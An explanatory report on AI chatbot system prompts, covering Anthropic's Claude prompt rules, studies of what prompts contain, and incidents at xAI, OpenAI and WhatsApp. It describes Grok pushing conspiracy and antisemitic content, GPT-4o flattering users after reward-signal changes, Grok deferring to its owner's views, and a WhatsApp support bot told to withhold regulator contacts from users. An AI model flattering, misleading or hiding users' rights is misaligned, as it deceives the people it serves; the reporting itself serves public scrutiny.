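Anthropic added an instruction to the Fable 5.1 prompt that Claude should not tell someone self-harm works, even if the person says it does. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains for this, but thinks the training conflicts with the model's learned tendency to agree with people. A line in the prompt then reinforces the safer behaviour.

### Politics

In July 2026 the Opus 5 prompt had about 250 words on politics and other contested questions. If a user asks for the case for a position, Claude should present the best case that its supporters would make and end with opposing views. It may refuse only if the position is very extreme. Claude may keep its own opinions to itself, and it can decline to give a yes-or-no answer to a complex question. The last rule first appeared in the Opus 4.7 prompt. Willison links it to people who force a model into a one-word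 answer and post the screenshot.

By 9 November the section was about three times as long. The US midterm elections of 3 November fell within this period, and most of the new text deals with politicians and voting. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the candidate's background, positions and actions without volunteering arguments from critics or supporters. If the user asks for a judgement, Claude should answer fully and add the strongest arguments from the other side.

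Anthropic also allows Claude to help people decide how to vote. Claude can compare the options with the user's priorities and name a candidate who fits them, but it is not allowed to name a party, even if the user asks. It is also not allowed to fill out a whole ballot or guess how someone would vote based on their ideology.

These rules are much more cautious than xAI's July 2025 rules for Grok, which at times explicitly allowed "politically incorrect" answers if they were well substantiated.

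### Copyright

Claude 4's copyright rules were in its search instructions, not its published prompt. Those instructions leaked in May 2025 and came to 6,471 tokens by Willison's count. Claude could use at most one quotation per reply, of fewer than 15 words, and no song lyrics. In one example, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a birthday party, and Claude offers an original poem about an ice princess. The rules also barred Claude from admitting to copyright infringement, since it is not a lawyer.

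In September 2026 Anthropic added a long passage on copyright to the published prompt for Fable 5.1. It bars Claude from reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books, even just a last line or a chorus. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word. The passage also prohibits drawing known characters or logos, including with code. Willison guesses that such drawings were not a problem before because Anthropic offers no dedicated image generator, and that Fable may now draw well enough with code for them to become one.

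In one of the passage's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Fable 5.1 the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. A single test proves little, but it suggests that a model may copy an example in its prompt instead of applying the general rule.

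The Opus 5 prompt has no such passage. It mentions only an `ip_reminder`, presumably about intellectual property, among the messages that Anthropic may insert during a chat.

### Keeping the prompt secret

Microsoft's rules for the Bing chatbot in 2023 were "confidential and permanent", and the same phrase appears in a template Microsoft offered to developers. Neumann and colleagues found that most providers keep their prompts confidential, and some also tell the model to decline requests to reveal them. Secrecy can protect a company's methods, make prompt injection harder and stop users from finding ways around safety rules.

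The published Claude prompts contain no such instruction. When Willison asked Claude in April 2026 for an exact copy of its tool descriptions, it listed 23 tools.

Anthropic limits what Claude says about some refusals. If Fable 5.1 declines a request for child safety reasons, it should state the principle without saying which words caused the refusal or where the limit lies. Anthropic argues that such details teach people how to rephrase the request.

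### Seven topics in 1,309 prompts

Claude's prompts are unusually long and detailed, so they are a poor guide to what system prompts in general contain. Neumann and colleagues studied a much wider collection, which they gathered in July 2025, in three steps:

1. They read 41 prompts line by line and labelled each instruction. Nine of these came from Anthropic, four from xAI, 17 from Microsoft's documentation and 11 from open-source projects in which the researchers could verify the text. They grouped the resulting 51 labels into seven themes.
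2. They used the themes as starting points for LLooM, a tool that finds concepts in text with the help of language models. It produced 240 concepts from the full collection, which the researchers sorted into a new set of seven topics.
3. They ran LLooM again to score each of the 1,309 prompts for each topic, both as a whole and in sentence-length pieces.

The table gives the final topics, each with an example from the Opus 5 prompt.

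| Topic | What it covers | Example from Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Role and identity | Who the AI is | The name of the selected model |
| Capabilities and domain | What it can do and knows about | It isn't a lawyer |
| Communication style | Tone and the form of replies | Swear only sparingly |
| Compliance, safety and security | Harmful or illegal content | No malicious code |
| Deployment and operation | Tools, time and technical setting | Features the user can switch on |
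| Values and principles | Objectivity, privacy, culture | The same treatment for every political side |
| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance, completeness | Most of the reply on the main answer |

All seven topics appeared in prompts for both general products, such as ChatGPT, and single-purpose ones, such as a German tutor for beginners. For most topics, the two groups' shares differed by only a few percentage points. Role and identity made up over 40% of the pieces in single-purpose prompts and over 25% in general ones. Deployment and operation appeared in over 40% of general prompts and a little over 20% of single-purpose ones, probably because developers of single-purpose products have less to explain about tools and settings.

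Of the 1,309 prompts, 1,107 (85%) are single-purpose, and all of those are custom versions of ChatGPT, so totals for the whole collection mostly reflect what people write when they set up their own chatbot. These prompts averaged 2,841 characters, compared with 11,714 for the nine from Anthropic. The researchers warn that the length of a passage is a poor measure of its importance, since a rule such as "be harmless" takes two words.

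### Whether a prompt is a list of past mistakes

Willison has suggested that a system prompt can often be read as a list of "all of the things the model used to do", just as a warning sign is often a hint that somebody once did something foolish. If he is right, Anthropic's archive documents its models' faults, including many the company never announced.

The idea can apply only to prohibitions and corrections. About a quarter of the Opus 5 prompt is information about products, recent events and the knowledge cutoff. Other lines give permission, for example to explain things with metaphors.

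It works well for a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which Anthropic has added and removed more than once:

| Prompt | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Present |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Absent |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Absent |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Present, with a reason |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Present, with a reason |
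| Opus 4.7, revised | 9 November 2026 | Absent |
| Opus 5, revised | 9 November 2026 | Present, with a reason |

When the rule disappeared in April, Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. Breunig calls the rule's return in Fable 5.1 a "hot fix", a quick repair for a fault that was hard to remove by training or that Anthropic noticed too late. On 9 November, Anthropic updated the prompts for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 but kept the rule only for Opus 5. This supports both explanations, since a house style rule would probably appear in both prompts.

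By the same logic, a rule that Anthropic gives to several models at once is more likely to be company policy. The procedure for children's medicine is identical in both November prompts. In November 2025, Anthropic also added a passage to three models' prompts saying that Claude doesn't need to apologise to people who insult it (Willison, 2025). But this test isn't reliable, because the voting rules look like policy and only Opus 5 has them.

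A second rule is harder to explain as a response to a mistake. The Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 said that Claude "does not want to foster over-reliance on Claude". It told Claude never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to continue. Fable 5.1's prompt omits the whole passage. If the prompt's rules existed only to correct the model's faults, the deletion would mean that the new model no longer encouraged people to stay. Breunig offers two other explanations but has no data for either. The rule may have made Claude end conversations abruptly, or it may have reduced how much people used the product.

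Anthropic had already left the passage out of the Opus 5 prompt in July, so the deletion probably had little to do with improvements specific to Fable 5.1. Both prompts keep a narrower rule on dependence, under which Claude should not ask users to stay if they indicate that they are ready to stop.

Even when a rule corrects a fault, its removal doesn't show that the fault is gone. Claude 3.7's prompt told the model to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, so that it would notice altered versions. Anthropic dropped the instruction for Claude 4. Willison then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a riddle in which a surgeon, explicitly the boy's father, says "He's my son!", and asked how this was possible. The model answered that the boy must have two fathers. It failed with and without the chat prompt, and still needed repeated prodding after Willison restored the old instruction. Anthropic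 may have removed the instruction because it didn't work.

A rule meant to fix one fault can also cause another. Breunig blames Fable 5's prose partly on an instruction to avoid bullet points, which gave no reason. The model wrote the same short points but packed them into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule in Fable 5.1 and explained that formatting can seem out of place in a friendly or emotional chat. In the plain-writing passage for Opus 5, which came later, Anthropic asks for short, direct sentences instead of "compressed or clever phrasing".

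Outside pressure is another source of rules. The leaked search instructions of May 2025 already banned lyrics. Anthropic extended that ban and moved it to Fable 5.1's published prompt within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company for training on databases of song lyrics. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

A rule can also leave the published prompt. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, but Fable 5.1's has no such rule. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its answer described a procedure of several attempts to redirect the user and then a warning, and attributed this to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the prompt still has a rule for ending conversations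 in a part that outsiders can't see.

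## 2025 and 2026: edited and hidden instructions that became public

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, far faster than it can change a model by training. In 2025 xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions for three public failures of the chatbot, which answers questions in posts on the social network X.

### Grok on South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When one user wanted to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok explained the "highly debated" claim and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a similar answer to a question about a picture of a dog. When people complained, Grok apologised and then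 returned to the subject. Czopek (2025) found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers in the fact-check *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

The replies stopped within a few hours. Late the next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" but did not quote the new text. The company also admitted that whoever made the change had got around its review process (TechCentral, *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight*, 2025).

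xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised a stricter review process and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also decided to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the statement, which IT-Online reproduces, xAI invited the public to review every change and comment on it.

The edit may have affected other subjects too. On 15 May Grok told a user that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream sources". By then, a user had got Grok to recite what seemed to be the altered prompt, which included an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives in general. The Decoder suggests that Grok applied this instruction to the Holocaust, probably without anyone at xAI intending it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on Grok having recited its prompt accurately, and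 xAI did not confirm it. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects again.

An earlier case shows that removing a line doesn't always restore the old behaviour. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found an instruction in its reasoning to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI for the change and said the company had reversed it.

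Yet Grok's answers to the same questions remained softer than before. In April it still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control over the model's output. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose such controls as well.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

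Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt, telling the chatbot to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to the edit and reported that xAI had removed the line on political incorrectness that Tuesday.

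xAI blamed different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which runs as follows:

1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the program code around Grok. The update unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use.
2. The instructions remained active for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled Grok's replies.
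3. xAI then ran ablations, tests in which researchers remove parts of a system to find out which part causes an effect.
4. The tests identified three passages. In the first, xAI told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". In another, it told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

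Two of these passages are ordinary style rules that a company might write for any social network chatbot. But on X, Grok's input included the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI concluded that Grok had copied their tone instead of refusing, and had set aside its "core values" to make its replies engaging. This agrees with Musk's remark on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

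Outsiders can't check the tests, because they would need the outdated instructions and the same version of the model. Some of the instructions are also missing from the public record. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the "tell it like it is" line and did not find it. Less than two months after xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, it blamed its worst failure on text it had not published. Willison suggested that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

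The edits that xAI did publish, as NPR, Czopek and Neumann and colleagues recorded them, are still informative:

| July 2025 | Edit to Grok's published prompt |
|---|---|
| 4–6 July | Added: assume bias in media viewpoints, and make politically incorrect claims if well substantiated |
| 8 or 9 July | Deleted: the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 12 July | Added: replies "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
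| 15 July | Added: replies must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok" |
| 15 July | Deleted: a passage on dry humour that also permitted vulgarity |

xAI thus restored the permission to be politically incorrect within days of deleting it, and at about the time of its apology. It presumably did not regard that line as the main cause. The timing supports xAI's account, since the line had been in the prompt since the weekend and the worst posts followed the code update. Both pieces of text push in the same direction, however, so the published line may have contributed.

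xAI used the line about Musk's beliefs to correct a separate fault in Grok 4, which it released on 9 July. When users asked the model "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or xAI had written on the subject. In an explanation quoted by Willison, xAI attributed this behaviour to the model's reasoning rather than to an instruction.

Experts disagreed about how much the July instructions explain. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" a chatbot's responses. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, put more weight on training. Developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet, and in Hall's view the new instructions made Grok more likely to reproduce the toxic parts of that text. Both views can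 be right, because a few lines can quickly bring out behaviour that a model has already learned but might have little effect on a model trained differently.

### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

By contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT flattered its users mainly because of its training, rather than because anyone had edited its prompt.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The new version praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training program makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI weights and combines several signals, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness.

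For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but invented numbers show how changing them can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training will make flattery more common.

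OpenAI didn't catch the problem in testing. The automated evaluations looked good, but no evaluation required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it said would reduce "much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no figures for the edit's effect and evidently did not consider the edit sufficient. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to adjust both its training methods and its system prompts to prevent a recurrence.

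Neumann and colleagues cite the Grok and ChatGPT incidents as examples of how editing a system prompt can dramatically alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT incident supports this only for the emergency fix, which was an edit to the system prompt. The paper also attributes Grok's July posts to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

### WhatsApp's notes to its support bot, October 2026

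In October 2026, instructions hidden in WhatsApp's help pages became public. On 8 October Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages in bulk, noticed text in a help page's code that the page never displayed. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Redact's founder published the results on 19 October in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), and WIRED reported on them the same day.

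The block that attracted the most attention was on the page about deleting an account. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Someone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait. WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days, and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The visible page explained these periods. In the hidden block, WhatsApp repeated them and added three prohibitions. The bot was not to:

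- recommend contacting "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority";
- suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually;
- recommend using another phone with an active number.

A set of instructions on the page about reporting and blocking applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The bot was not to quote WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or engage in legal debate. It was also not to cite privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "including when a user raises them directly". It was to refer the user to a qualified legal professional.

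Most of the blocks were harmless. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) lists clarifications of words that users confuse, pointers to the right help page and descriptions of paid plans. Some blocks protected users, for example by forbidding the bot to suggest entering a false age. A few were restrictive, such as an instruction to treat waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" if a user had lost their number.

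WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for the WhatsApp Support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which the company had fixed. A spokesperson said WhatsApp wants its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

This explains most of the block on legal action. A support bot that discusses its company's liability could mislead users and create legal trouble for the company. The ban on mentioning regulators is harder to defend. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that a bot can mention that a regulator exists without giving legal advice. WhatsApp itself tells users in its European privacy policy that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority. The GDPR gives people that right in Article 77 and the right to have their data erased in Article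 17.

The evidence for the wording is strong because WhatsApp acknowledged the instructions and the Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the account deletion page contains the hidden block. But Redact did not test the bot's answers, so outsiders don't know whether the bot followed the instructions.

It is also unclear whether the bot still reads the instructions. According to Redact's timings, reported in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026), the two main blocks were still there on the evening of 15 October, and all 102 instructions had gone by the early hours of 18 October. WhatsApp had described the bug as one that made the text visible, so fixing it would hide the text from the public but not necessarily from the bot.

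The blocks were near a page element named `HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude`. "LLM" stands for large language model, so the name suggests that WhatsApp's software added this text when it passed a help page to the bot. If so, when a user asked about deleting an account, the harness would fetch the relevant page and include both its visible and hidden text in the request. The bot's system prompt would not need to mention regulators, so WhatsApp could have published it in full without revealing the ban.

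According to Redact, the bug also made WhatsApp's server send the instructions to Google's and Bing's web crawlers, which were not the intended recipients. Redact found no such text in 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages, although they use the same system as WhatsApp's.

### The argument over disclosure

People who want companies to publish their system prompts argue mainly that owners can use prompts to control what an AI says. After Grok's posts about South Africa, the investor Paul Graham wrote that it would be "really bad" if the owners of widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly" (Fortune, 2025). Babuschkin had defended openness on similar grounds, writing in a post he later deleted that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

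Neumann and colleagues add that users learn how to interact with a chatbot from its answers. If they can't see the prompt, they may mistake a company's choice for a limitation of the model. A locked-out WhatsApp user, for example, could conclude that the bot knew nothing about regulators. Prompts are also easier for outsiders to assess than training methods, because companies write them in ordinary language.

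Disclosure can work quickly. The Verge reported the "politically incorrect" line in xAI's system prompt for Grok on 7 July 2025, a day before Grok's worst posts. The posts still appeared, but by then reporters had a dated copy of one suspect instruction.

Companies that keep their prompts secret worry about imitation, evasion of their safety rules and prompt injection. A prompt may also describe a feature that the company hasn't announced.

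The worry about imitation is the weakest of these. Determined competitors can already read leaked prompts, and copying a prompt does not reproduce the training of the model it was written for. The worry about evasion is more serious, but it justifies withholding only particular passages, such as the exact limits of a refusal. Anthropic already publishes its general refusal rules while keeping other instructions private. Cornelißen advises developers to assume that every instruction will leak and to write nothing that would embarrass them on a front page.

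Publishing the main prompt would not have been enough in any of these cases. xAI's repository lacked a line that the company blamed, WhatsApp's instructions were in its help pages, and ChatGPT's flattery came from training. Disclosure would be useful as a check only if it covered all the text the harness can add to a request and gave the dates each version was in use.

### What users want

In their survey, Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people about system prompts. They based the survey on the topics they had found in existing prompts, so that participants could judge particular kinds of instruction and not only the general idea. The questions covered four areas:

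- the benefits and risks that people see in system prompts;
- the values that they want prompts to reflect;
- how comfortable they are with different types of prompt;
- how much they want to know about prompts and how much influence they want over them.

The participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency. They also wanted meaningful control. What they considered meaningful depended on which aspect of the chatbot's behaviour an instruction governed, so a single switch for showing or hiding the whole prompt would not satisfy them.

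A survey of 109 people can show a strong preference but is too small for fine comparisons between groups. It also measures what people say they want, and few users may ever read a prompt of several thousand words, even if they would like it to be public. They could still benefit if journalists and researchers read it for them, as happened with Grok. The researchers also say that a company has to decide whether to reveal anything and, if so, what to reveal, to whom and in what form.

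### What US purchasing rules require

The US government addressed system prompts in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. The neutrality principle requires vendors to be transparent about ideological judgments.

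Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), agencies' guidance must let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", so a vendor can comply without disclosing its prompt. The order also directs officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

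Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. The US order only lists disclosing the prompt as one of several ways a vendor can satisfy a government customer, and it gives the public no right to read the prompt.

The White House budget office issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the memorandum took effect on 11 March 2026 and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

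## 2026: counting what fills a full chatbot prompt

Anthropic's published prompts contain little about tools, while leaked copies of the same prompts contain thousands of words about them. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 prompts from 62 companies by function. They conclude that a leaked prompt is more like a configuration file, which stores a program's settings, than a statement of the company's values.

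### How the researchers built the collection

The researchers merged four public GitHub collections, using versions from June and July 2026. They removed files that contained only tool definitions, along with build scripts and the manuals for Claude Code's tools. Tool definitions inside longer prompt files presumably stayed, so the word counts probably include many of them. Only 31 of the 407 files are official, all from Anthropic's archive. The other 376 are leaks or reconstructions.

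The same prompt often appears in more than one collection. To find copies, the researchers compared every sequence of five consecutive words. The ferry chatbot's rule "Answer in at most two sentences" has two such sequences, "Answer in at most two" and "in at most two sentences". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two files, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

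J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two files from one company counted as copies if J was at least 0.85, unless their names showed that they belonged to different models. The exception matters because J can reach 0.97 for the prompts of two Anthropic models released on the same day. Counting each set of copies once left 370 different documents, but the researchers kept the copies in their word counts.

### More than half the words concern tools

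A program then split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph. It put each whole block into one of eight categories, choosing the category whose typical words the block matched most strongly. Suppose the ferry company wrote, "Use the forecast tool only for today or tomorrow, and never advise anyone to sail in a storm." If the words about tools gave the strongest match, all 18 words would count as tool text, including the safety rule.

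| Category | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Format and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Defence against injected instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The 58% figure is too high for an average chatbot. The collection includes 108 prompts for coding assistants and 22 for other autonomous agents, and tool text makes up over 80% of the text in each group. Based on their numbers and average lengths, these prompts contain about 31% of the collection's words. The remaining prompts, mostly for chat assistants, can therefore average at most about 48% tool text.

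The program also makes many mistakes. The researchers checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found 35 (73%) in the right category. Tool text and safety text each scored four out of six. The researchers scored the sample automatically instead of having people label it, and six blocks per category are too few for a margin of error. The 73% gives every category equal weight. Weighting the scores by each category's share of the words lowers it to about 65%. Tool text would probably still be the largest category, since two thirds of its 58% is 39%, before adding any tool text that the program put in other categories.

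Measured with a readability program, the share of difficult words fell from roughly 30% in short prompts to 15% in the longest. This is independent support that fits the idea that long prompts are long because of plain, repetitive text about tools.

The researchers also looked at 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 concern tool use, 478 files and code, 468 format and 121 copyright. Only 56 concern harmful content, about one for every 11 on tools. But almost half of the lines fall outside the nine categories the researchers give counts for.

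The ratio also depends on how a company words its rules. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian documentation page that quotes the prompt in English, includes bans on helping with weapons and malicious code. Both begin with "Claude does not", so a search for emphatic words would probably miss them.

### Five Claude prompts in published and leaked form

For five Claude models, the researchers could compare the prompt that Anthropic published with a leaked one.

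| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Ratio | Published text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 | 76% |

On average, safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published prompts but 8.9% of the leaked ones. Tool text makes up 17.1% of the published prompts and 57.2% of the leaked ones. Someone who reads only the published version will overestimate how much of the full prompt is about safety.

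Even so, the leaked prompts contain more safety text than the published ones. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives about 1,060 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. The difference in tool text is much larger, with about 530 words in a published prompt and 11,600 in a leaked one.

The published prompts contain some tool instructions. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) has about 200 words on searching for tools and reading the instructions for a file type before working on a file. That is only 6% of the prompt, so the average of 17.1% seems high. The program may have counted descriptions of Anthropic's products as tool text.

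In the published Fable 5 prompt, the sections on refusals and user wellbeing have about 1,670 words, more than half of the text. If the leaked Fable 5 prompt contains both sections unchanged, they make up less than a tenth of its 17,501 words.

Descriptions of other leaked copies indicate what the extra text covers. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, 2026) lists blocks on memory, tools, artifacts, search and connections to other services. A Hugging Face forum post, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, counts 22 tool definitions in a 120-kilobyte copy.

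### What the overlap reveals about the leaks

The last column of the table shows how many of the published prompt's five-word sequences also occur in the leaked one. If P is the set of sequences in the published prompt and L the set in the leak, the overlap is:

C = |P ∩ L| / |P|

The earlier measure, J, would be misleading here because the Fable 5 prompt is 6.5 times as long as the published text. Even a perfect leak of the prompt would score only about 15%.

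C falls quickly when the wording differs, because one changed word can break five sequences. The Fable 5 prompt has about 2,670 sequences, and roughly 320 of them (12%) are missing from the leak. Either about 64 changed words scattered through the text or one rewritten passage of a little over 300 words could cause this.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from web search rather than errors in the leak, because Anthropic's published prompts, unlike the leaked ones, are for chats without it. In the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to say it doesn't know when asked about message limits. In the unofficial copy in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, Claude should search Anthropic's documentation first. This change affects three published paragraphs, which total 112 words. If the researchers' copy has the same change, it accounts for about a third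 of the missing sequences.

Four of the five leaks contain 76% to 94% of the published sequences, which is good evidence that they include Anthropic's real core prompt. But the comparison can't confirm any text that Anthropic hasn't published. For Fable 5, it supports about 2,400 of the 17,501 leaked words (13%), and nearly all the tool text is in the other 87%.

Evidence for the unpublished part is weaker. The description Fable 5.1 gave Willison of its own prompt matches the structure of the leaks, with blocks on memory, search, citations and files after the core. Matching copies in different collections would also be evidence, but 341 of the 407 files appear in only one collection.

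The Sonnet 4.6 leak contains only 38% of the published sequences. The researchers flag this result but don't explain it. Web search is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should affect the other pairs too. The leak may come from a different date than the published prompt, or the model may have paraphrased its instructions when reciting them. The collection seems to include a second Sonnet 4.6 file, and comparing against it might show whether the leak is the problem. Without Sonnet 4.6, the average overlap rises from 76% to 86%.

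Leaks are also a poor record of how a prompt changes. From one published Claude prompt to the next, Anthropic added and removed an average of 1,319 words for Sonnet and 1,424 for Opus. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049. The researchers attribute this to instability in the leaks rather than in the product. But some of the difference must come from length, because the leaked prompts in the five pairs are more than six times as long as the published ones.

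All five pairs come from one company, so they can't show whether other companies' full prompts have a similar balance. xAI's public repository might allow a similar comparison for Grok.

### Configuration file or statement of values

Word counts are one reason to call a prompt a configuration file, and another is that prompts need the same maintenance as software. The leaked prompt for Claude Cowork has 34,900 words, including 922 details that can go out of date, such as model names, dates and web addresses. Many of these are repeats, since 753 of them are mentions of 15 model names. Conflicting instructions can also build up. In 286 of the 407 files, the researchers found both instructions to give short answers and instructions to give long or thorough ones, though these may apply to different situations.

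Developers also reuse prompt text much as they reuse code. The coding assistant RooCode began as a modified copy of another one, Cline, and 54% of the five-word sequences in its prompt also occur in Cline's. The prompts of Anthropic's Chrome assistant and Perplexity's browser assistant overlap by 40%. Patsakis and colleagues can't tell whether one company copied the other or both followed a common convention. They recommend that developers keep dated versions of their prompts and test each change, as they would with code.

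But length is a poor measure of importance, as Neumann and colleagues warned, and Patsakis and colleagues accept that "a single sentence can carry decisive policy weight". In the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic's rule on weapons and harmful substances takes 42 words, or 0.24% of the leaked prompt's length, and covers every request on the subject. A leaked rule on how many tool calls Fable 5 should make for each question takes 116 words. Breunig shows that Anthropic cut that rule to 17 words for Fable 5.1, which reduced the share of tool text without changing anything Anthropic values.

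Tool instructions can also express values. According to Sankrityayan, the leaked Fable 5 prompt forbids Claude to choose a taxi or booking service that the user hasn't named, even in a hurry. It also tells Claude to ignore stored notes such as "always agree". The first rule protects the user's choice and the second protects honesty, but a program that sorts text by keywords could easily label them as tool or memory instructions.

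Besides running the program, the researchers labelled each file by hand as operational, cautious or truth-seeking, and these labels also weaken the conclusion for chatbots. All the prompts for coding assistants were labelled operational, but 152 of the 155 chat prompts were labelled cautious or truth-seeking. One person assigned the labels, so they are imprecise, but the contrast is too large to be an accident.

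Most of the text in a full prompt therefore does explain how to operate a product, as the study concludes. This doesn't mean that the prompt reveals little about the company's values, at least for chatbots. The study does not test whether the differences between prompts change how the models behave.

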